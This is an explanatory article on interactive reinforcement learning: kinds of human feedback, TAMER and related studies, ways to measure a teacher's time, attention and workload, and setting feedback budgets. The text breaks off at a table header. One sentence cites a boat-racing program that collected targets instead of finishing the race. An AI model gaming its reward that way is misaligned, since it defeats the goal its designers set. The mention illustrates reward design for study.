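# The cost of human feedback in interactive reinforcement learning

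## How a person teaches a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a person, who watches the program or robot practise and judges, advises or corrects it. This help often speeds up learning and sometimes supplies a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a score. It also takes the person's time and attention, which are limited because people tire and have other work.

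The person who helps is the teacher, and the program or robot is the learner. In many experiments, a second program answers in the person's place. This simulated teacher never tires, so these experiments can measure how much feedback a learner needs but not how much time and effort a person spends giving it.

### Learning from reward alone

A robot arm might have to sort cups by colour, red into the left-hand bin and blue into the right-hand one. At each step the robot is in some state, which consists of the colour of the cup in front of it, whether the gripper holds the cup, and which way the arm points. It then chooses one of four actions: grasp, turn left, turn right or release. The action leads to a new state and a reward, which is a number, say 1 when a cup lands in the correct bin and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means finding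 a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Many learners find their policy through Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the learner's estimate of the future reward it will earn if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. Once the estimates are accurate, the learner only has to pick the action with the highest one. Until then it also has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, revises the estimate after every step:

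new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward.

Suppose that α is 0.3, γ is 0.75 and every Q-value starts at 0. A red cup needs three actions in order: grasp, turn left, release. A learner that acts at random completes that sequence about once in 64 tries. The first success raises only the release's Q-value, to 0.3. The second raises the turn's Q-value to about 0.07, and the third raises the grasp's to about 0.015. With ten steps instead of three, a learner acting at random would succeed about once in a million tries.

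Better algorithms pass credit back faster than this, but they still struggle with sparse reward. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) link sparse reward to heavy use of practice data and to difficulty working out which earlier action earned the reward. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) write in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that basic methods could need millions of samples to find the best policy. A simulator can supply those easily, but a physical arm that takes five seconds per action would need about 58 days of uninterrupted practice to complete a million actions.

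A teacher can shorten the wait for a reward. If someone says "good" as the robot turns left with a red cup in its gripper, the turn gets a score before any cup has reached a bin. Other tasks are difficult because no adequate reward exists. Metz and colleagues give the example of a household robot in a new home, which has to learn where its owners like things put away and which behaviours they want it to avoid.

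### Kinds of feedback

Teachers can tell a learner several different things.

- In a judgement, the teacher says whether what the learner has just done was good or bad, with a key press, a number or a word.
- In action advice, the teacher names the action to take in the present state: "turn left".
- In a correction, the teacher replaces a particular action or movement with a better one, for instance by nudging the arm from the wrong bin to the correct one.
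- In an intervention, the teacher takes over control for a while, perhaps to steer the arm clear of a shelf of glasses, and then hands it back.
- In a comparison, the teacher watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one, without having to say why.
- In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task, by remote control or bodily, while the learner records the states and actions.

These kinds of teaching differ in what the teacher has to know. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that few people could demonstrate helicopter flight, and that a robot may have more moving parts than any simple controller can handle. An onlooker can still judge the result in these cases. Advice is also hard to give when the teacher can see that something went badly but not exactly why.

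The effect of feedback depends as well on which part of the learner it changes. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi distinguish four.

One way to teach the learner is through its reward. The teacher's score F is either added to the environment's score R, so that the learner works towards R + F, or replaces R altogether. Judgements and comparisons are often used this way. However, a badly designed reward can misdirect the learner. The survey describes a boat-racing program that collected special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish.

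Feedback can also change the policy directly. The learner treats advice, or in some systems a judgement, as evidence about which action is right. Nobody has to express the goal as a reward, but the teacher must know a nearly optimal way to do the task. A correction can work the same way, since it pairs a state with a better action.

When a teacher guides exploration, they influence only what the learner tries, and the learner still learns from the reward that follows. Interventions also influence exploration, because they change which states the learner sees. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) liken advice to a lucky exploratory move. They found that how much the advice helps depends on the learner's initial Q-values. A learner that starts with high values everywhere keeps trying new actions before it repeats the advised ones, so the same advice helps it much less than it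 helps a learner that starts with low values. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe guided exploration as the most natural and sample-efficient approach, though they cite only one study for this.

Finally, feedback can change the value estimates. A demonstration can set the Q-values before practice begins, or the learner can blend values derived from the teacher with its own. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi found too few studies of this method to rank it against the others.

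### Who decides when the teacher speaks

In the simplest and most common arrangement, the learner practises and the teacher decides when to give feedback. Of the 22 entries in Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's table of selected systems, 16 have a learner that waits passively for feedback. The learner needs no extra machinery, but the teacher has to keep watching, even through long stretches that need no comment. *Ask-AC* (2022), which proposes a learner that takes the initiative, criticises continuous monitoring by an adviser as cumbersome and expensive.

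Alternatively, the learner can ask for advice, an idea about as old as the field. Clouse, who had published *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992) with Utgoff, developed it in his doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). As Torrey and Taylor describe it, his learner asked a teacher for advice whenever its confidence in a state was low, and it estimated that confidence from the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values there. If every action looks equally good, the learner has no basis for choosing. Asking frees the teacher from constant watching, but the learner decides when to interrupt. A learner with badly wrong Q-values can also be confident in the wrong action and fail to ask for help.

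The learner and the teacher can share the decision about when advice is given. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a learner sends a request to its teammates, and each decides whether to answer. An adviser replies only if it has advice allowance left and its uncertainty about the learner's state is low. In one version, it also checks that the choice of action matters enough in that state. The learner then follows the majority of the answers. The advisers are all programs. In a human version, the learner could signal that it needs help and the person could decline, which would spare the person some interruptions but leave some requests unanswered.

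### Early experiments with human teachers

Knox and Stone credit *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) with pioneering the use of advice in reinforcement learning, but note that many early advice-taking systems required people to write their advice in a scripting or programming language. Other researchers gave people a simple reward button and assumed that they would use it as the algorithm required.

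Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested that assumption. They built a computer game in which a simulated robot, Sophie, learns by Q-learning to bake a cake. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Eighteen people trained Sophie by dragging a mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show what the reward was about, although the algorithm did not use this information. The experimenters told participants they could send feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task.

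People still tried to tell Sophie what to do. Fifteen of the eighteen rewarded an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to use it next. For eight people, fewer than half of the object messages were about the object Sophie had last used. A Q-learner applies any reward to what has already happened, so some of these rewards reinforced the wrong actions.

The teachers also favoured praise. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most participants showed this bias in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. They may have wanted to encourage her, or they may have given up on negative rewards because these produced no visible reaction. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

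The third observation was that the number of rewards per action, which averaged 0.77 over the session, rose through the first three quarters of training. Based on earlier work, the researchers had expected feedback to fall off as people got used to the task. Participants said in interviews that they gave more feedback once they saw it was working. This timing suits standard reinforcement learning poorly, because early rewards help it more than late ones. The rise is also weak evidence about stamina, because participants stopped when they liked and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie baked.

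Knox and Stone argued that an attentive person who presses "good" has already considered where the action will lead. The learner can therefore treat each judgement as a label on recent behaviour, instead of adding up judgements over the future as it would with rewards. They built the TAMER framework (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this idea, introducing it in *TAMER* (2008) and developing it further the following year.

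A TAMER learner keeps a model that predicts how the teacher would judge each action in the current state, and it takes the action with the highest predicted score. When the teacher gives a judgement, the learner adjusts the model to reduce the error in its prediction. When the teacher is silent, the learner leaves the model unchanged, since the teacher may have looked away or may have been satisfied and left. The basic version has no separate rule for exploration, so the learner tries a different action when disapproval has lowered the predicted score of a bad action below that of another.

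People react too slowly to judge each action separately in a fast task, so TAMER spreads each judgement over several recent actions. Knox and Stone tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and the learner assigned each key press to the car's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

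Their most striking result came from Tetris. Nine people trained learners that cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. Among the published methods in their comparison, the strongest early performer was a learner that used the game's own reward. It cleared 5 lines by the third game and peaked at 50 after about 120 games. A rejected variant of it reached about 42 lines by the third game but lost the skill by the fifth. The TAMER figure leaves out part of the human effort, because each trainer had already completed two practice runs. Knox and Stone's instructions to trainers allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment.

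In Mountain Car, nineteen trainers produced a smaller advantage. Their learners beat a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five episodes, then the algorithm caught up. The benefit depended on the trainer, and learners taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the algorithm. A computer science background did not seem to matter, since the four trainers without one did at least as well as the other fifteen.

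*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) added reward from the environment to the human judgements used in the original method. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to tasks with much more complex states.

### Too little feedback and too much

With too little feedback, the learner falls back on slow trial and error. Past some point, though, more feedback may bring little improvement. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could use their two keys to make the learner play better. Much better play was still possible. Knox and Stone cite a program that cleared more than 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games without a teacher.

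A simulated experiment in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) varied the amount of advice given to a learner that had to cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The simulated teacher gave advice either about every cell or only about the holes and the goal, which made up 20% of the cells. When the advice was fairly certain, the two learners performed about equally well. When it was highly uncertain, a learner advised about every cell still did better than one given no advice. An unsure teacher may therefore have to give more advice to achieve the same effect.

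Torrey and Taylor warn that a teacher that advises too often could hinder a learner that differs greatly from it. Their own experiments are inconclusive. In Pac-Man, none of the teachers harmed a learner that represented the game differently, but each could give only 1,000 pieces of advice, roughly half the number of steps in one well-played game.

A human teacher can tire before the learner has mastered the task. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), twenty people taught a Mountain Car learner, with half a second to respond at each step. A session ended when the participant believed that the car had learned the task or grew tired of helping. Someone planning such training can cap the amount of feedback in advance, or assign a penalty to each piece and let the learner weigh it against the expected gain. A sensible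 cap or penalty depends on how demanding the teaching is for the person who does it.

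## Measuring the burden on the teacher

The burden of teaching consists of time, attention, interruption and mental effort. No single instrument measures all four, so researchers count the teacher's actions, time them, record how teaching affects the teacher's other work, or ask the teacher how the teaching felt. The choice of measure matters because two measures can rank the same pair of methods in opposite orders.

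### Choosing the unit first

Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, reviews programs that outline regions in images, such as tumours in scans, and learn from people's corrections. These programs are not reinforcement learners, but anyone who teaches a reinforcement learner has the same accounting problem. Sporring writes the total human cost C of n rounds of correction as a sum:

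C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The burden of the first round on the person is c₁, that of the second is c₂, and so on. The sum has no meaning until the researcher chooses a unit. A round in which the person finds nothing to correct adds nothing to the sum if the unit is a mark on the image, but it does add to the sum if the unit is a second. In an experiment by Benenson and colleagues that Sporring discusses, people took about four seconds to decide that no click was needed. They also finished rounds of four clicks faster than rounds of three, so counting clicks would rank those rounds wrongly.

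Studies that measure the burden in seconds also need to say whether they count active or elapsed time. Active time covers only the periods when the person is working with the learner, while elapsed time runs from start to finish and includes any waiting. In another study in the review, a physician outlined hearts in 933 scans with a program's help. The last ten took 122 seconds each on average, against 421 seconds by hand. These timings include the time spent inspecting the image but leave out any pause of 20 seconds or more. If the physician spent some of those pauses waiting for the program, the work took more of the physician's time than the timings show. By the last ten scans, the program had already learned from more than 900 hearts, so those timings don't show how much time it saved over the whole job.

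Researchers should choose the unit for measuring the teacher's burden before the experiment starts. Otherwise they can record several measures and report whichever makes their method look best. The unit also affects the learner's behaviour. If the learner is penalised a fixed amount for each request, grouping requests doesn't reduce its penalty, even when grouping would save the teacher a lot of effort.

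### Counting what the teacher does

The simplest measure is the number of pieces of feedback. Software can log it exactly, and the count works the same way for simulated and human teachers. However, it leaves out the time the teacher spends watching and deciding, and it counts a key press the same as a five-minute demonstration.

The number of requests includes every time the learner asks for feedback, even if the teacher ignores the request. This is closer to a measure of interruption, because a person has to notice a request before ignoring it. It does not measure how hard each question is or how the requests are spaced.

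Researchers can measure attention by counting states watched, which are the states in which the teacher must look at the learner whether or not feedback follows. Amir and colleagues (2016) use this kind of measure to compare ways of deciding when to give advice. A teacher who comments on 50 states out of 1,000 has given 50 pieces of feedback but may have had to watch all 1,000. The time spent watching also depends on how long each state lasts. A thousand states last two and a half minutes in a game that moves every 0.15 seconds, and about 83 minutes on a robot arm that takes five seconds per action.

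### Timing the teacher

The length of the teaching period, from the start of a session to its end, measures how long the person has to be available, including waits while the learner updates. It overstates the burden if the person can do other things between requests.

Active minutes are the time the teacher spends watching, thinking and responding. They give a fairer picture of the work itself but leave out waiting and the time it takes to get back into an interrupted job. To measure this restart time, researchers can count context switches, which are the teacher's moves between other work and the learner, and time how long each return takes. A count alone is not enough because some jobs can take longer to resume than others, such as writing a contract compared with stacking boxes.

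A researcher can measure several of these burdens together by giving the teacher a second job with a measurable output, such as copying words, and comparing that output with what the same person produces without a learner to teach. A drop in output reflects the time spent answering the learner and returning to the job, along with any lingering distraction. The result depends on the job chosen. Some people will keep up their output by neglecting the learner, so the researcher also has to record the quality of the teaching.

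The number of requests and the time they take from the teacher can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. In session A, the learner makes 60 requests spread through the day. Each takes the teacher 5 seconds to answer and another 25 seconds to return to other work, for a total of 30 minutes. In session B, the learner makes 120 requests in six blocks of 20. Each answer again takes 5 seconds, but the teacher spends 25 seconds returning to other work only once per block, so the total is 12.5 minutes.

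Session A: 60 × (5 + 25) = 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes

Session B: (120 × 5) + (6 × 25) = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes

Session A takes the teacher more than twice as much time as session B, because the teacher has to return to other work 60 times instead of six. Counting requests gives the opposite ranking, since B has twice as many. So does timing only the answers, which take 10 minutes in B and 5 in A.

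The ranking depends on how long a return takes. If every return took less than about 5.6 seconds, B would take more of the teacher's time. A block of 20 questions might also be harder to recover from than a single question, but each return in B would have to take 200 seconds before the two sessions took equal time. Timing a few real returns would therefore help someone planning such training decide whether to group requests.

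### Averages and single sessions

A planner might limit teaching to an average of 15 minutes per session. Sporring points out that a limit on expected time does not limit the time any individual session takes. If nine sessions take 10 minutes each and a tenth takes an hour, the average is exactly 15 minutes, which is within the limit, but one teacher has worked four times as long as planned. This could easily happen with a learner that queries the teacher whenever it is uncertain, because it will send the most queries in the sessions where it performs poorly.

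Keeping every session within a 15-minute limit requires a rule for when the learner stops asking for help. The learner might make no new requests after 14 minutes, which leaves the teacher a minute to finish the last answer. The planner must also decide what the learner does next, since a robot that can no longer ask for help may need to stop moving.

### Human time in a driving experiment

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, measured human effort as time. They were improving D-COACH, a method in which the teacher watches the learner act and indicates the direction in which an action should change, such as further left or less acceleration. The learner then computes a better action to aim for:

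target action = action taken + h × e

Here h is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of the correction, and e is a step size chosen in advance. When the teacher is silent, h is 0 and the learner makes no correction. The learner trains its policy towards the target and stores the correction to learn from again later.

The learner receives only images, which it must first reduce to a few useful features. In the basic version, the teacher first records demonstrations, and a neural network called an autoencoder learns from them to compress and reconstruct images. Only then can the teacher start giving corrections. The enhanced version needs no demonstrations because it trains the autoencoder and the policy together while the teacher corrects the learner.

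Ten people aged 20 to 27 used the arrow keys to teach two driving tasks, in sessions limited to 20 minutes. One task was a racing game seen from above, and the other was steering a small simulated robot by its on-board camera. The researchers measured how much human time each version needed before the learner first reached set scores. The enhanced version needed about 45% less human time in the racing game and more than 80% less in the robot task.

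Almost all of the time saved came from dropping the demonstrations. In both tasks, recording them took longer than the enhanced version needed to reach its highest score level. Once corrections began, the two versions improved at a similar pace, with a very slight advantage for the enhanced one, so the researchers would have found little difference if they had started timing at the first correction.

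Their figures leave out the time the basic version needed to train its autoencoder, when a teacher might have had to wait, so the elapsed time saved could be larger than reported. However, a learner that reaches a score once may not be able to hold it. The researchers also gave no workload questionnaire, so the experiment cannot show whether the remaining minutes were harder work.

The same paper includes tests with a simulated teacher. In the racing game, a version without the autoencoder reached less than half the full version's score after 20 minutes of practice. A conventional deep reinforcement learning algorithm made no noticeable progress in that time.

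### Asking teachters about workload

Ten minutes of teaching can feel much more demanding to one person than to another. Researchers usually measure this with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and her colleagues developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. Three of its six scales concern the demands of the task, and the other three concern the person's interaction with it.

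- Mental demand is how much thinking, deciding and remembering the task required.
- Physical demand is how much bodily activity it required.
- Temporal demand is how much time pressure the person felt.
- Performance is how successful the person thinks they were.
- Effort is how hard they had to work to reach that level of performance.
- Frustration is how irritated, discouraged or stressed they felt.

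According to NASA's manual, the person marks each scale on a line with 20 intervals, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. They then look at all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. The overall score is the weighted average:

workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

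Suppose a teacher who has spent an hour answering a robot's questions gives the ratings 70, 10, 60, 30, 50 and 80, in the order of the list, and the weights are 4, 0, 3, 1, 2 and 5. The weighted ratings add up to 990, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a workload of 66. A plain average would be 50. The weighted score is higher because the teacher gave the most weight to frustration and mental demand, which also had the highest ratings.

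Many researchers skip the weights and use the plain average, known as the raw index. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies that used or discussed the questionnaire. In the 29 that compared the two versions, the raw index was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for the full version because it gives more insight at a reasonable burden on participants. Researchers can use either version if they keep to it throughout and publish the six separate ratings.

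The separate ratings can show what makes a task hard. *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019) includes ratings from people who controlled robots remotely in three tasks. Mental demand was only slightly higher for stacking a tower than for searching for an object, at 13.2 against 12.2 on a 21-point scale. Time pressure was about twice as high for stacking, at 12.2 against 6.0, and frustration was also higher, at 13.1 against 7.5. A designer who wanted to make stacking easier might look first at its pace.

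A lower score on the performance scale means that the person felt more successful. In *RoboBlockly Studio* (2026), students who learned programming with an AI assistant and a robot averaged 6.08, compared with 6.83 when they had only the assistant. They therefore felt slightly more successful with the robot.

Scores from different studies are often impossible to compare. The RoboTurk researchers added up the six ratings, so their total of 76.9 for tower stacking is not a score out of 100. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024), participants used scales from 0 to 10. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) describes a version with scales from 1 to 7 and no question about time pressure. Comparisons within a study are safer as long as the researchers control the order of the tasks, because Hart warns that doing a very different task immediately beforehand can influence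 the ratings.

There is also no agreed score above which workload is too high. Hart thought that researchers were a long way from finding one that would hold across tasks. The entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, rates the index at 38% on a checklist for scale development. The index also does not measure tiredness directly. An earlier version had a fatigue scale, but NASA dropped it as irrelevant to workload, so researchers who want to know whether teachers are tiring need to ask a separate question.

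Despite these limits, the questionnaire can detect workload that a count of feedback would miss. Hart notes that watching for rare events seems undemanding but can impose an extremely high workload because it is so boring. A teacher who watches a competent learner for an hour and presses two keys may experience the same kind of workload.

The timing of the questionnaire also matters. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), 26 people completed it after giving a robot ten demonstrations, which gives one score for the whole set. Participants in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) completed it after each of two rounds, so the researchers could compare the rounds. To get ratings for each part of a session without interrupting the teaching, researchers can replay a video of the session and ask for the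 ratings then. NASA reports that this method lost little information in two simulation studies.

An annoyance rating is quicker because the teacher answers only one question, such as how annoying the last request was on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers can repeat it during a session and link the answers to particular requests, although asking too often would itself become annoying. The rating also misses effort that people do not resent, since someone may enjoy teaching a robot and still be exhausted afterwards.

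Sensors can record physiological signals continuously while a person teaches, without requiring the person to answer questions. In Hart's review, 6% of the studies included such measures, which she lists as those of the heart and circulation, muscles, skin and brain. The signals are hard to interpret, since a faster heartbeat might come from mental strain, excitement or the physical work of moving a robot arm. Researchers need a resting measurement for each person and usually a questionnaire to help interpret the readings.

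### Satisfaction and trust

Teaching can also leave people dissatisfied or change what they think of the learner. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues asked novices to guide learners through a maze in Minecraft. Twenty-four people took part in an experiment without hazards, and 30 in one where the learner failed if it entered water. Each person taught four learners. One followed each piece of advice for one step, another for five steps, and a third for one step after a two-second delay. The fourth followed advice only 60% of the time.

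The unreliable learner caused by far the most frustration and scored worst on perceived intelligence and performance. When participants explained in their own words what had frustrated them, 67% in the first experiment and 50% in the second mentioned whether the learner complied with advice.

Longer training did not always mean more frustration. In the maze with water, the delayed learner took much longer to train than the one that responded at once, yet it caused the least frustration. The researchers suggest that a short pause gives people time to decide on their next piece of advice. In an earlier experiment by Krening and Feigh, where teachers could see the whole maze, the delayed learner received the worst ratings. A pause may therefore help only when the teacher needs time to work out what is happening.

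The amount of advice was also an ambiguous measure of burden. In the experiment without hazards, people gave less advice to the learners they taught later, except for the unreliable one, which kept them engaged. The researchers attribute the decline to fatigue or loss of interest, but someone looking only at the advice count could have mistaken it for a lighter burden.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, tested whether giving feedback affects trust. They showed 153 people 90 images in which a program had supposedly marked human faces. Everyone said whether each result was correct, and one group also had to fix the mistakes by removing or drawing boxes. The researchers told this group that the program would learn from the corrections between rounds, but they had prepared every result in advance.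 Accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same depending on the version a participant saw.

People who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate, even when it appeared to improve. The effects were modest, and the difference between the groups explained about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants remembered mistakes better after fixing them, or that they resented the extra work. Only the group that made corrections heard that the program would learn, so the study could not separate the effect of correcting from the effect of believing that the program was learning.

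The same researchers separated the two in a follow-up, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. The first experiment had 107 participants in four groups, two of which reused data from the original study. Telling people that the program was learning made no significant difference. Those who made corrections thought the program had changed for the worse. Their trust was not significantly lower, contrary to the abstract, and the difference in perceived accuracy just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050).

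Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants adjusted the program's list of the five most relevant words, a task with no single right answer. Giving feedback had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think people react less negatively when feedback is partly a matter of opinion. But the text program also gave explanations, which could account for the difference.

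The evidence that teaching lowers trust is weak, and none of it comes from reinforcement learning. The risk seems greatest when someone spends a session fixing obvious mistakes and will later rely on the learner, as when a warehouse worker trains a robot and then works beside it. Asking two or three questions about trust at the end of the session would take little time.

The table suggests a main measure for each of several common settings, along with others worth recording.

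| Setting | Main measure | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated teacher answers | Requests or pieces of feedback | States watched |
| A person watches the learner throughout | Length of the teaching period | Task Load Index |
| A person answers requests between other jobs | Work completed on the second task | Context switches and return times |
| A person demonstrates or guides a robot by hand | Active minutes, including preparation | Physical demand and effort ratings |
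| The learner asks frequent, brief questions | Active minutes plus return times | Annoyance ratings |
| A person teaches for a long time | Workload ratings for each part of the session | A separate fatigue question; physiological signals if practical |
| The teacher will later rely on the learner | Active minutes | Trust and perceived accuracy |

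## Setting how much feedback to give

After choosing a unit for the teacher's burden, a planner decides how much burden to accept. The planner can set a feedback budget, which caps the total for the whole training run, or a penalty, which the training program subtracts from the learner's score for each piece of feedback.

### Budgets and prices

Let n be the number of answers the teacher gives, and let R(n) be the return, meaning the total reward the learner can expect to earn after that much teaching. With a budget of B answers, the problem is:

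maximise R(n), with n no greater than B

With a price of λ per answer, it becomes:

maximise R(n) − λ × n

A feedback budget is easier to set than a penalty for each answer, because the planner doesn't have to express the teacher's time and the learner's reward in the same unit. A budget suits a teacher who has one free afternoon, but it gives the learner no incentive to stop early, even if the last answers add almost nothing. A penalty suits a planner who could arrange more teaching and wants to know when to stop.

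If each answer helps less than the one before it, setting a price per answer and setting a budget of answers lead to the same choices. At a price of λ, the learner should keep asking until the next answer would add no more than λ to its return. A budget of B answers therefore corresponds to a price equal to the gain from the Bth answer, which economists call the budget's shadow price.

Suppose that a cup-sorting robot succeeds 60% of the time without a teacher, and that n answers raise its success rate to:

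success = 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−n/50))

A robot that always succeeded would save its owner 1,000 minutes of sorting, and a less reliable one saves proportionally less. After n answers, the next one is worth about:

1,000 × (0.4 ÷ 50) × e^(−n/50) = 8 × e^(−n/50) minutes

The first answer is worth nearly 8 minutes, and the value halves with every 35 answers after that. If an answer takes 2 minutes of the teacher's time, the owner should stop when the next answer is worth 2 minutes:

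n = 50 × ln(8 ÷ 2) ≈ 69

If an answer takes 4 minutes, the best number of answers falls to about 35. If it takes more than 8 minutes, the robot should not ask at all. A budget of 50 answers is best when each answer takes 8 × e^(−1), or about 2.9 minutes. That budget is too small if an answer takes 2 minutes and too large if it takes 4.

| Answers | Success rate | Net minutes saved at 2 minutes an answer | Net minutes saved at 4 minutes an answer |
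|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 600 | 600 |
| 35 | 80.1% | 731 | 661 |
| 50 | 85.3% | 753 | 653 |
| 69 | 89.9% | 761 | 623 |
| 100 | 94.6% | 746 | 546 |
| 200 | 99.3% | 593 | 193 |

With 200 answers the robot is almost perfect, but its owner is worse off than with no teaching. Near the best number of answers, though, a mistake makes little difference. At 2 minutes an answer, any number from 50 to 100 comes within 16 minutes of the best result. The planner can therefore work with a rough estimate of the minutes per answer, as long as it isn't wrong by a factor of three or four.

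Doubling the time a perfect robot would save raises the best number of answers as much as halving the time each answer takes. At 2 minutes an answer, for example, the best number would rise from 69 to 104 if a perfect robot saved 2,000 minutes instead of 1,000.

### When the curve is unknown

In practice, nobody knows in advance how the success rate will depend on the amount of feedback, but a planner can teach in batches and test the learner after each one. At 2 minutes an answer, a batch of ten takes 20 minutes, so it has to raise the success rate by 2 percentage points to be worth the time. An improvement that small is hard to detect. When the true success rate is near 90%, it takes about 900 test runs to estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point. With a physical robot, the planner may have to judge the trend over several batches instead.

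A planner with a budget can find the right price by trial. In the robot example, a price of 2 minutes leads to 69 requests, which exceeds a budget of 50. The planner can raise the price and train again, or adjust it during training, until the robot makes about 50 requests, which happens at a price of about 2.9 minutes. This controls only the average number of requests, so a teacher who needs a firm limit on each session also needs a cap. The calculation also assumes that every answer has the same price, although fatigue can raise it as a session goes on.

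Some budgets don't correspond to any price when the first answers bring no improvement. For example, a robot might succeed 60% of the time until it has received 40 answers, and 90% of the time after that. The 40 answers together are worth 300 minutes, or 7.5 minutes each. The robot should ask for all 40 at any price below 7.5 minutes and for none at any higher price, so no price leads it to ask for 20. A planner with a budget of only 20 answers should ask for none or find a kind of feedback that works sooner. The right amount therefore depends on the shape of the learning curve, and experiments with simulated teachers have found several shapes.

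### More feedback on harder tasks

Several of these experiments vary the request rate, which is the probability that the learner requests feedback after an action. At a given rate, the total number of requests depends on how long training lasts. A learner that requests feedback after 10% of its actions makes 100 requests in 1,000 steps and 100,000 in a million.

In *Interaction in reinforcement learning reduces the need for finely tuned hyperparameters*, Stahlhut, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2016) trained simulated arms with one, two or three joints to reach a target. When the learner requested feedback, a program checked whether the last movement had taken the hand further from the target. If it had, the learner undid the movement and tried another.

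The researchers tried 22 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, on each arm. With one joint, feedback made almost no difference to learning speed. With two or three joints, the learner that asked for feedback at almost every step learned faster than the one without feedback in every combination, but the gap nearly disappeared when the settings suited the task. Some of the benefit of feedback in these experiments therefore came from making up for poorly chosen settings, and a planner might get the same benefit by using computer time to tune the settings instead of using the teacher's time for feedback.

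Stahlhut and colleagues then varied the request rate from 0 to 0.99. With the two-joint arm, a rate of 0.1 already helped, most of the gain came by 0.3, and learning speed then levelled off. The three-joint arm needed more feedback and learned less steadily until the rate reached its highest value. The two-joint result resembles the curve in the cup-sorting example. It probably overstates what a typical learner would gain, because the researchers picked the settings that had shown the largest difference between learning with and without feedback. They ran only ten learners for each rate, which they acknowledge may be too few.

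In *A robust approach for continuous interactive reinforcement learning*, Millán-Arias and colleagues (2020) studied a different task, balancing a pole on a moving cart while disturbances change the conditions. According to a later summary by Harnack and colleagues, they found that very frequent feedback could delay the start of learning, although learners given it finished improving at the same time as those given less. They concluded that intermediate rates were best, and suspected that too much advice could slow learning even when all of it was correct. If the extra feedback brings no lasting gain, the lower rate is better whenever feedback has a cost.

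### Five robot arms and eleven request rates

Harnack and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why studies disagreed about the best amount of feedback. They used the same kind of teacher as Stahlhut and colleagues, a program that flags movements away from the target so that the learner can undo them. They simulated two real robot arms: the arm of the NAO, a small humanoid, with two or four active joints, and the KUKA, an industrial arm, with two, four or seven.

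The learner received a reward of 1 for reaching the target zone and 0 otherwise. Feedback affected only which movements the learner kept, not its reward. For each of the five arms, the researchers trained 20 learners at each of eleven request rates (0, 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and 0.99). They did not use a rate of 1 because the teacher is sometimes wrong. An arm may have to move its hand away from a target before it can reach it, and a learner that always undid such movements could get stuck.

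The researchers measured how often each learner missed targets with no teacher and no chance to undo a movement. They chose the training settings for the learner without feedback and used the same settings at every other feedback rate. The results therefore estimate what a planner would gain by adding feedback to a system that already works reasonably well.

| Simulated arm | Earlier in training | Later in training |
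|---|---|---|
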